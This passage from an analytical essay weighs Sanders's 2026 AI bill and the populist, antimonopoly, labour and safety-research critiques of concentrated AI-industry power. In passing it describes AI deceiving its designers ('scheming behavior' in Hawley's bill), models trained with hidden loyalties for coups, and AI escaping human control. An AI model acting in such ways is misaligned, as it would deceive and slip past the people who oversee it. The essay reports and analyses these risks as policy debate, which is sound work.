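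Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since. Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

### The speech of 2 December

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, as Gioino points out, so the speech changed no law. He combined three complaints in about 13 minutes.

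He said that AI threatened the economy and might destroy many millions of jobs. He cited the November votes against data centres as proof that the public wanted action, and urged Congress to defy the Big Tech oligarchs who spend "hundreds of millions of dollars" on campaigns and lobbying. Giella reports that he then said there was "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" and threaten humanity's existence.

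Sanders links corporate money, job losses and extinction risk through Congress. He argues that companies pay politicians to leave them alone, and that companies left alone will replace workers and build systems they don't understand. His argument therefore gives people who care only about wages and people who care only about extinction the same reason to object to the companies' influence over Congress.

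Sanders also presented extinction as a consumer safety issue. If a toy maker sold a toy that killed children, he said, the government would investigate, and every state would close a restaurant that made its customers sick. Yet Congress lets companies develop a product that experts say could kill everyone. The comparison is persuasive but inexact, because regulators usually act against toys and restaurants after somebody has been hurt. New medicines are a closer match, since a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, which is roughly what the bill would require of AI.

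Sanders conceded that he was not an expert and that the fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This reasoning requires some estimate of the danger, even an imprecise one, because a pause would also delay any good AI might do. Sanders himself said that AI and robotics could benefit humanity under proper controls.

According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), Sanders cites warnings from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Musk, Alexandr Wang of Meta, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Awkwardly, Musk is also one of the "AI oligarchs" Sanders condemns. Sanders assumes that businessmen who call their own product deadly must mean it. Critics who think the warnings raise money would reply that they are closer to advertising. Hinton and Bengio sell no AI, so the case can stand without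 the executives, and quoting them adds little beyond drama.

No leader of Meta signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the company opposed California's first AI safety bill. But in November 2026 Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Meta trails the leading AI companies, so his warning can't be an attempt to protect its lead, though Meta would gain from a slowdown that bound only its competitors.

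Sanders made a weaker argument when he said that recent failures that disrupted banks, flights and email might be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. The Trump administration said the failures were not major coordinated attacks.

### Bannon, Hawley and the populist right

Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the Future of Life Institute organised the event, having issued 33 principles in March for what it calls a pro-human movement, including that humans must remain in charge of AI.

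Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, writes that the two men agree that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is too slow to restrain it. Both had already opposed data centres. They also describe the industry in much the same words. In a podcast episode called "Stopping the AI Oligarchs From Stealing Humanity", Bannon said that Silicon Valley does "not care about the little guy".

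The institute gave a platform to two men who often call the owners of AI companies oligarchs, which an organisation that wanted to protect those companies would be unlikely to do. A supporter of the distraction argument could still point out that the institute has taken money from Musk's foundation and that one of its founders invested early in Anthropic.

The alliance has limits. Sanders wants to work with China on AI safety, and his bill relies on international agreements that would mean little without China. Bannon has for years been one of the American right's fiercest opponents of the Chinese government. They might agree on stopping American companies but disagree about how to stop anyone else. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) describes AI as scrambling the usual political alliances, and this is perhaps clearest on the right. Trump wanted AI to speed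 up, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026). The day before the assembly, he had called the warnings a hoax.

Some Republicans were worried about losing control of AI almost a year before the assembly. On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme under the Department of Energy. It covers systems that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the same threshold California uses.

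The text of Hawley's bill on congress.wiki defines a "loss-of-control scenario". It also defines "scheming behavior", meaning that an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, an "adverse AI incident" would include either of these, as well as a threat to critical infrastructure or a significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. The definition covers both runaway AI and damage to competition and people's rights, so Hawley, at least on paper, was worried about both.

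Hawley's bill has not advanced. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists two co-sponsors, a Democrat from Connecticut and a Republican from Tennessee. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which later received Sanders's bill too. Republicans held the Senate throughout, so the lack of progress suggests that Hawley speaks for a minority of his party.

The table sets the two populist bills beside what Amodei asked for in November 2026.

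| | Sanders and Casar | Hawley | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI | All advanced AI for the pause, superintelligence for the ban | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | New leading models |
| Main requirement | Stop | Take part in federal evaluation | Admit outside evaluators, test before release, wait before building on a much stronger model |
| Who is in charge | A new cabinet-level agency | The Department of Energy | Government agencies or organisations they license |
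| Superintelligence | Illegal | Defined, and subject to evaluation | Not banned, but a speed limit on self-improvement |

The columns by Sanders and Amodei differ widely, which counts against the idea that populists like Sanders merely repeat the companies' message. Amodei opposes a general pause, and nothing in his plan would make his company's central ambition a crime.

### Reich on a rigged system

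A week after the assembly, Robert Reich, labour secretary under President Clinton, tried to explain the alliance between Sanders and Bannon in a column in The Mining Journal, *The rise of AI populism* (2026). He argues that the most powerful force in American politics is anger at a system that seems rigged against working people. In his account, both parties had avoided turning this anger on the corporate elites that paid for their campaigns. Republicans directed it at immigrants and other scapegoats, and most Democrats directed it at Trump. AI, which Reich calls "Exhibit A", may now be turning that anger on the companies.

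As evidence of the rigging, he cites official figures showing that workers' share of the economy fell from above 65 per cent in 1947 to a record low of 52.9 per cent in mid-2026. Most of that decline happened before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have caused it. But the decline helps explain why so many people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies when their executives began talking about replacing staff.

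Reich mentions the risk to the human species in the same sentence as data centres and jobs, as another thing the conference wanted to stop. If he is right about the anger, the extinction warnings strengthen the complaint about profits rather than compete with it, because a person who already thinks the rich risk other people's livelihoods will easily believe that they risk lives too. His account is an interpretation, not a measurement, and most of the reasons voters gave that autumn for opposing data centres were local.

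### If the makers believe it

In *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, the left-wing magazine Current Affairs bases its case on what the companies themselves believe and avoids the question of whether the danger is real. It adds that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why the public gives "ruthless private companies" such power over the future.

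An executive who warns of extinction but continues with the product is either knowingly endangering everybody or misleading the public, depending on whether the executive believes the warning. A populist can make either charge without knowing anything about neural networks or deciding whether Sanders has been fooled.

Executives answer first that the models on sale today are not the ones they fear. Evan Hubinger, for example, considered the current risk low and was worried about systems that don't exist yet. This is a reasonable defence of selling Claude, but not of using the proceeds to build its successors. Their second answer is that somebody less careful would build the technology instead. This has some force as an argument for one company to continue, but very little against a ban that applied to everyone, at least inside the United States. The remaining argument would be about China.

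### Would the bill protect the monopolies?

Conservatives also charge that fear of extinction serves somebody's interests. In the Legal Insurrection blog article *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, Chastain (2026) accuses Sanders of using the warnings to expand the state, and objects that his rules could strengthen the technology monopolies he claims to oppose.

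This objection is most likely to be right about the pause. While it lasted, nobody could train a model to compete with the leading ones, and the companies that own the leading models could keep selling them. Those companies would also save much of what they now spend on research. The pause would end only when a new agency was working and had written its rules, which could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller project, opened a year after Congress created it. OpenAI and Anthropic might spend a year or two earning more from a market that newcomers couldn't enter.

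Some of the large developers' protection from competition could outlast the pause. A review of every advanced model costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and Sanders and Casar's summary includes no exemption for small companies. The board advising the agency would consist of AI experts, many of whom have worked for the leading developers or own their shares. Stigler would have expected those developers to try to influence the appointments.

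The rest of the bill would work against a monopolist's interests. A monopolist wants to keep competitors out and then grow, but Sanders would forbid the growth that matters most to investors, with prison and dissolution as the penalties. Chipmakers and cloud companies would lose orders during the pause. If a pause did increase the leading developers' profits, the government could recover some of the money through Sanders's June proposal that it own stakes in AI companies and pay Americans from them. Combining that proposal with the ban in a single bill would be the obvious reply to Chastain, but Sanders has not done so.

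A populist who fully accepted the objection might still vote for the bill. Someone who thinks there is a real chance of extinction should be willing to accept two years of large profits at OpenAI in exchange for reducing that chance.

### What each side thinks the other gives away

Left-wing writers who call the warnings a distraction agree with Sanders about who owns AI and what those owners want, but they disagree with him about whether he is unintentionally helping the companies.

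These critics think Sanders first concedes the argument about what AI can do. Seymour thinks anyone who accepts the warning has accepted the part of the sales pitch that investors pay for. When a socialist senator tells the country that AI may soon control the planet, the claim reaches people who would not have believed it from Sam Altman. The critics also think Sanders lets the industry supply the experts. No laid-off worker or neighbour of a data centre was listed as a speaker at the September briefing, although Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had asked in 2023 for such people to have a say. Their third objection is that he puts political effort into a danger that may never arrive. Paris Marx, who has criticised the bill, wants rules against the harm AI does now.

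This last complaint has some merit. In March, Sanders proposed halting data centre construction, which would have helped people worried about their electricity bills. The bill he now plans to bring back concerns the most advanced models. Curi thinks he is preparing to make existential risk the next political fight before the 2028 presidential election. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals.

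Populists who accept the warnings think the sceptics concede more than they do. If loss of control is a delusion, as Marx says, then ordinary regulation will do, and the case for taking the technology out of private hands loses its most urgent reason. The sceptics also end up agreeing with Trump and Huang about the danger, at a time when both argue that the companies should move as fast as they can. Leigh Phillips complains that the left is hostile to whistleblowers. Sanders, by contrast, treats them as allies and cites Hinton's warnings against his former industry.

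Both sides assume that the other's mistake helps the companies, but neither has shown it. The sceptics would need evidence that Sanders's speeches make investors keener on AI, or that he has dropped other measures to make room for the ban. Sanders would need evidence that articles like Seymour's make politicians less willing to restrain the industry. Some evidence about Sanders's priorities should arrive soon. Gioino reports that Sanders is set to lead the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee again, with the power to hold hearings. The committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and if he gives most of them to superintelligence and few to wages, the sceptics will be able to cite those numbers as evidence of distraction.

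## Other critiques of concentrated technology power

People on both sides of the dispute over Sanders's bill agree that a few companies have too much power over AI. They can agree because the case against that power doesn't depend on the extinction warnings, and much of it predates the warnings. Lawyers, economists, journalists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have made at least five versions of the case. They disagree about where the power comes from, so they propose different remedies, and only some of their arguments require the warnings to be false.

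### Control of chips, cloud and data

Antimonopoly campaigners object to a company's dominance even when its prices are low. Lina Khan made this argument about Amazon in a 2017 law review article, four years before she took over the Federal Trade Commission. For decades, American courts had mainly asked whether a company's conduct raised prices for consumers. Khan argued that this test would overlook the power of a company that kept prices low for years while its rivals came to depend on its warehouses and website. Matt Stoller, an antimonopoly writer, traces the argument's populist history in *Goliath* (2019). One of his heroes is Wright Patman, a Texas congressman who fought banks and chain stores for decades before younger Democrats removed him as chair of the House banking committee in 1975.

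*Artificial Power*, an AI Now Institute report (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), applies the argument to AI. From about 2012, developers found that they could improve their models simply by using more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had the most of both, and they hired the researchers who knew how to use them. A start-up that wants to compete today has to rent computing power from a cloud company, which is often also its investor and competitor. The start-up often needs that company's products to reach customers, too. So AI has mostly strengthened firms that were already dominant.

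Their best illustration is the US Justice Department's case against Google. The department had proved that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and in 2025 it asked the judge to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues infer that AI start-ups can't grow without a large company's infrastructure. That is too strong, since ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, though a browser would have brought many more. The three had also feared that AI would help a monopoly avoid a break-up. It did, but the judge refused to order the sale that September partly because chatbots had begun to provide real competition to Google.

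Another of their examples is the lawsuit Khan's commission filed in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British processor designer. Nvidia gave up the deal two months later, and Arm then went public and did better than forecast. One company's success during a chip boom can't prove much, but the worry about the merger was reasonable because Arm licenses its designs to Nvidia's competitors.

Brennan and colleagues also argue that the largest companies benefit whether or not AI succeeds, because they own the data centres. Anthropic's contracts partly support this, since the company must pay even for computing power it doesn't use. But a bankrupt customer can't pay, so the cloud companies would lose heavily if AI failed completely.

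In June 2025 the report claimed that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. That forecast has held up poorly. Anthropic's revenue multiplied over the following year, though both it and OpenAI were still losing money. The mistake weakens the report's case less than one might expect, because the report claims its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well". It calls for breaking up the largest companies, banning the most harmful uses outright, stopping the industry from evaluating itself, and building unions strong enough to bargain over how employers use AI.

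In *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the same report, the AI Now Institute argues that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. It says extinction warnings have the same effect because they also make flawed systems look all-powerful. The institute compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes it famous. It also thinks the warnings have encouraged an arms race with China and reduced the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

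The claim about China is another case where it is hard to say that "Big Tech" benefits. Fear of dangerous AI in Chinese hands has helped justify American export controls on advanced chips. Those controls protect American model developers from competitors but also stop Nvidia from selling its best processors to a very large market.

Antimonopolists can also take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. In late 2023 Khan estimated that risk at about 15 per cent, higher than the minimum Evan Hubinger later gave. She spent the rest of her term on mergers and on the cloud companies' stakes in AI developers. However, Timnit Gebru, Meredith Whittaker and Brian Merchant were among the advisers on *Artificial Power*, so the antimonopoly and distraction arguments share some of their best-known supporters.

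### Surveillance and cloud rent

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, and Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, think that technology companies have changed capitalism itself and that breaking them up would not be enough.

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff describes how Google, under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, began to use the data left over from people's searches to predict which advertisements they would click, and sold these predictions to advertisers. Steering people's behaviour makes the predictions more reliable, so companies gain from doing that too. A small company would have the same incentive as a large one, which is why Zuboff wants laws against the trade in predictions about people. Brennan and colleagues describe a newer form of this business, in which shops and taxi apps use personal data to set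 a different price for each customer.

The writer Cory Doctorow objected in 2020 that Zuboff believes too much of what advertising companies tell their clients about their ability to control minds. He thinks most of the companies' power comes from monopoly, and that people see what Google shows them because they have few other places to look. Critics later made the same criti-hype complaint about extinction warnings, but Doctorow was objecting to a critic of the industry who had not mentioned extinction.

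Varoufakis argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that the largest platforms have replaced markets. Amazon, for example, decides which customers see a trader's goods and takes a cut of every sale. Varoufakis calls this cut "cloud rent" and compares it to the share of the harvest that a feudal lord took from his peasants. In his analogy, ordinary manufacturers are the lord's vassals. Varoufakis would give every employee one share and one vote in the company they work for, and wants users and workers to organise boycotts and strikes against platforms together.

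The feudal comparison fits some parts of the AI business better than others. Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud suppliers look much like rent. But the largest cloud companies invest heavily under pressure from competitors, as ordinary capitalists do. They spend tens of billions of dollars a quarter on Nvidia's equipment alone, whereas medieval lords spent little on improving their land.

Neither book is about extinction. Zuboff wrote before the public warnings of 2023, and she describes a danger to people's freedom to decide their own lives. Varoufakis is more direct in his cover endorsement of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025). He recommends the book as protection against Big Tech's utopian hype "and the resulting dystopian dread", so he seems to think the hype causes the fear.

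### Hype, labour and empire

*The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, comes closer to the distraction argument than any other book discussed here. Bender co-wrote the 2023 reply to the pause letter, and Hanna is a sociologist who used to work on AI ethics at Google. The book opens with a forum in Washington in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

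Bender and Hanna contrast those guesses with two arrests in Detroit. Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020, after a facial recognition search of 49 million photographs wrongly matched his driving licence to a shoplifting video. In February 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error. Both are Black, as are most people known to have been misidentified this way. Bender and Hanna call talk of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" while a few companies take other people's work and data and sell poor substitutes for good services.

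The forum is weaker evidence of distraction than it looks. It was the eighth of nine that Schumer held that autumn, and its announced subject was doomsday scenarios, so a question about p(doom) was to be expected. Other forums dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, which suggests that the Senate's attention was fairly broad.

In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, Bender and Hanna accept that some signatories of the public statements are genuinely concerned, while others are helping to run the con. They add that nearly all "doomers" think AI development is good on balance, and that many have made careers out of it. They told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that people who promote AI and people who fear it are two sides of one coin. They have applied this view to allies too. In May 2026 they devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to criticising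 a panel on AI's existential threat that Sanders had held with Max Tegmark.

Their remedy starts with dropping the term "AI", which they call marketing, and saying what a machine automates: a decision, the sorting of images, a recommendation, a transcription or translation, or the production of text and pictures. This is useful advice for lawmakers, since a rule for police face recognition would make little sense for a chatbot. It works less well for the agents of 2026. A program that plans a task, writes code and runs it on other people's servers does produce text, but calling it a text generator leaves out the more important fact that it acts on those servers.

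A hostile blog review, *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that the book describes the AI of 2020 and that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the products. The criticism is persuasive because AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, so the technology is hard to dismiss as a con. But it doesn't address the Detroit arrests.

Karen Hao, a journalist who first reported from inside OpenAI in 2019, compares the leading AI companies to colonial powers in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that they take land, water, data and cheap labour from people who have little say. In a 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she gives the example of a data centre in New Mexico that a firm called Greater Kudu LLC arranged to build. Residents learned only after the deal closed that Greater Kudu was Meta.

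In Hao's account of the warnings, OpenAI contains two factions, "boomers" who expect AGI to bring utopia and "doomers" who expect it to kill everyone, and both conclude that they must control AGI themselves. This describes the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well, since both companies justified their existence by the danger of leaving AI to others. It poorly describes people who want governments to ban superintelligence, because under a ban nobody would have one to control.

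Hao also wants guardrails that push companies to build tools that help workers rather than replace them. For instance, an AI tool may help a doctor make better diagnoses, while a chatbot that replaces the doctor may give dangerous advice. She takes the idea that companies choose between these paths from two economists.

### Who chooses what AI is for

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology doesn't automatically make workers better off, and that the people who decide what to build usually build what suits them. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson.

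Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages depend on how much an employer gains from hiring one more person, whereas economists often expect machines to raise wages because they raise output per worker. Suppose 100 workers in a warehouse handle 10,000 parcels a day. The owner installs robots, and 20 workers now handle 12,000. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 600, but the robots do the handling, so the owner has no reason to hire another worker or raise wages. If the owner had instead bought scanners that let each of the 100 workers handle 150 parcels, each extra worker would have become more valuable to the owner.

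Acemoglu and Johnson's historical evidence includes the first British textile factories. Output grew for decades while wages barely rose and people worked longer hours. Pay improved later, when new industries needed workers and when unions and the vote gave those workers some power. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore want stronger unions, taxes that no longer favour machines over employees, a tax on digital advertising, and the break-up of the largest technology companies.

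They also explain how a small group gets its way without force, by persuading everyone else that its vision of the future is the natural one. This resembles the distraction argument because it treats public speech as a source of power. But the theory applies at least as well to optimists, since an executive who promises that AI will cure cancer asks for the same deference as one who warns that only careful companies should build it.

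The dispute over the distraction argument began in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when few of the firms involved had much to sell. Acemoglu himself wrote in *The Washington Post* that the AI people should fear was already here, and that worry about a distant superintelligence drew attention away from lost jobs and manipulation. Scott Alexander replied within days, and soon afterwards wrote an essay asking when worrying about one thing makes people worry less about another.

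The main difficulty for Acemoglu and Johnson is that designers have less control over how a general-purpose system is used than over how a robot or a scanner is used. The same model can advise a doctor or replace one, and the hospital decides which. If so, rules for employers and stronger unions would matter more than the choices of model developers. Their theory still holds, because it is about bargaining power, but Hao's hope of making companies build the helpful kind of AI becomes harder to realise.

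### Safety researchers who fear the owners

Some people who study extinction risk worry about powerful humans as well as powerful machines. In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, published a report on how a small group could use AI to take control of a country.

Anyone who seizes power needs helpers, and helpers can refuse. The August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove this check. The Forethought report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey no one else. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later uses. Or a few people could have exclusive use of AI that plans, persuades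 and hacks far better than anyone else's.

*Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the report to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations that April because of its skill at hacking. If armies come to rely on autonomous weapons, somebody with sole use of such a model might disable some of the weapons, take over others, and so decide the outcome of a constitutional crisis. Armies don't yet rely on autonomous weapons that heavily, and Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards, two months later. But the case shows that two kinds of safety can conflict, because restricting a dangerous model keeps it from criminals but also gives its owner an advantage over everybody else.

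Davidson and his co-authors would reduce that advantage by giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties. A populist could support all of these measures, none of which requires an AI that disobeys. The most obedient AI would also be the most useful to someone plotting a coup.

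Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of power that nobody plans. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for work about 60 per cent. If AI does most of the work, that need disappears:

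- Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that let AI decide faster and more cheaply.
- Money stops flowing to workers, so the economy produces less of what they want.
- The companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still.
- Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to voters, as oil-rich states often do now.

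People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing all influence. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, leaving them unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, so their paper is an extinction warning in which corporate lobbying is one of the causes. One co-author, David Krueger, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and its organisers credited him with the idea of making it a single sentence.

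Kulveit and colleagues also see a risk in sharing the gains through state payments. They argue that if citizens come to live on these payments, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. In South Korea, two companies, Samsung and SK hynix, will supply roughly a quarter of national tax revenue in 2027 if other taxes stay near their 2025 level. Korea is still a healthy democracy that depends on its workers, but a fund that citizens own outright would probably protect them better than a dividend that a later government could withdraw.

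The figures for pay deserve some caution because sources measure labour's share of the American economy differently. Kulveit and colleagues say the share has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, while the official series that Robert Reich cites shows a long decline, most of which came before ChatGPT.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people slowly lose control, because people who are losing their incomes might stop the process. American voters rejected data centres in dozens of towns in 2026, well before AI had replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economic pressure would wear down such resistance, but they admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing the loss of control. They suggest at least measuring it, for example by AI's share of GDP and the proportion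 of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

Torres, a long-standing critic of extinction talk, also treats danger and unaccountable power as one problem. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent while professing respect for democracy. Truthdig published the essay 18 days before it reprinted Richard Seymour's.

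### If the warnings are right, and if they are wrong

The warnings combine two predictions: that AI will become far more capable than people, and that people will then be unable to control it. But AI could become very powerful and still do exactly what its owners tell it, or it could stay limited, so that there is no superintelligence to control. The table shows how each critique holds up in these two cases and in the case where both predictions come true.

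| Critique | AI becomes powerful and escapes control | AI becomes powerful but obeys its owners | AI stays limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction argument | Mostly fails, though firms could still profit from the warnings | Holds in part: the public fears the machines and overlooks their owners | Strongest |
| Antimonopoly | Diagnosis holds, but break-ups could add to the danger | Holds | Holds |
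| New kinds of capitalism | Hold, but seem minor | Hold | Hold |
| Labour and ethics | Evidence of present harms holds, the charge of hype fails | Evidence of present harms holds, the charge of hype fails | Holds |
| Steering technology | Holds, and supports not building such AI | Strongest | Holds |
| Safety researchers on power | Holds, as one danger among several | Strongest | Mostly fails |

If the danger is real, breaking up the leading developers could make it worse. Suppose each developer working on the most advanced AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one disaster is then about 4 per cent with four developers and about 18 per cent with 20. Smaller companies might be less capable and so less dangerous, however, and four giants would find it easier to resist a regulator. Still, an antimonopolist who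 shares Khan's estimate might prefer public control, or Sanders's ban, to many competing laboratories.

Whether the people warning of extinction are sincere matters much less than whether they are right. Their sincerity counts against the version of the distraction argument that alleges intent, and against Bender and Hanna's claim that some signatories are running a con. It has no bearing on Khan's complaint about dependence on Amazon or on the wage of the twenty-first warehouse worker.

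El Louadi ranks risks by the evidence for them, so that priorities can be set without knowing which future will arrive. He puts lost jobs and concentrated power on a first, observable level and misaligned superintelligence on a second, speculative one. The ranking is sensible, but it needs updating after the break-ins of 2026, which people observed. Evidence alone also can't settle priorities, because a speculative harm may be irreversible by the time anyone observes it.

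### What the distraction argument adds

The other five critiques mainly concern ownership, dependence and decision-making, which investigators can check using contracts, market shares, wages and voting rights. The distraction argument concerns the effects of powerful people's public statements. Natasha Lennard, for example, objects that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves no room to discuss data centres and war machines while executives grow rich. To test this, researchers would need to know what people would have talked about without the extinction warnings, which is much harder to establish than who owns a company such as Anthropic.

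O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the claim about speech most precisely. He argues that technology leaders present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Predicting that AI will arrive whatever anyone does discourages opposition, and claiming unique expertise encourages the public to trust these leaders. Critics who focus on ownership could miss this influence because it does not appear in contracts.

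The industry's largest gains don't seem to have needed the extinction warnings, however. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, lists what its billionaires have won from Washington: more fossil fuel production, lower corporate taxes, subsidies for chip makers and data centres, favourable trade policies and military spending on AI. He attributes much of this to their alliance with Donald Trump, who calls the warnings a hoax. In his account, one Silicon Valley faction fears extinction, while another wants to build AGI as fast as possible. The billionaires' political programme serves both factions.

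Extinction warnings may affect who joins the AI industry more than what the industry gets from governments. Bristow and colleagues point out that the warnings help AI companies recruit, because a job sounds important if it could decide humanity's fate. Few people can train the best models, so an advantage in hiring could be worth more than one in advertising. Anthropic is the obvious example, since its reputation for taking the danger seriously attracts researchers who share the fear. But people with that fear are also the ones who resign in public and demand tougher laws, as Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo did.

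Bristow and colleagues argue that news organisations also profit from extinction stories, because frightening stories attract readers and pessimists tend to sound intelligent. Economic populists rarely mention this incentive, which could explain much of the coverage even if AI companies had no strategy to encourage it.

Some researchers who study present harms reportedly want people who warn of extinction to acknowledge that the warnings benefit technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Someone who expects AI to escape control could agree to that without giving up any other position. This version of the distraction argument is compatible with all five of the other critiques, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to ignore the warnings.

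The distraction argument also has no remedy of its own beyond shifting attention away from extinction. Its supporters borrow their proposals from the other critics. One example is Merchant's call for workers to organise. The merits of these proposals don't depend on whether anyone has warned of extinction.

| Critique | What its supporters think is wrong | Where the power comes from | What they say about extinction warnings | What they would do |
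|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction argument | People overlook present harms and corporate gains | Public statements that direct attention, attract investment or shape rules | They serve the firms, by design or not | Talk about, and regulate, what AI does now |
| Antimonopoly | A few firms dominate, and others depend on them | Control of chips, cloud computing, data and access to customers | The AI Now Institute thinks they help the industry; Khan takes the risk seriously | Break up firms, block mergers, ban the most harmful uses |
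| New kinds of capitalism | Platforms live on personal data or on rent | Prediction and steering of behaviour; ownership of the places where people trade | Zuboff's book is about other dangers; Varoufakis sees the dread as a result of hype | Outlaw the trade in predictions; give employees equal votes |
| Labour and ethics | Firms take work, data and resources and sell poor substitutes | Hype, secrecy and a mission that attracts believers | A ruse, or the belief of people who want control | Reject the hype, name what each machine automates, build tools that help workers |
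| Steering technology | Owners choose machines that replace workers | Ownership, weak unions and the ability to persuade | Acemoglu called worry about superintelligence a distraction in 2021 | Strengthen unions, change taxes, favour technology that makes workers more valuable |
| Safety researchers on power | A few people, or nobody, could end up in control of society | AI that replaces the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers need | The danger is real, and concentrated power is part of it | Share access, check models for hidden loyalties, measure and protect human influence |
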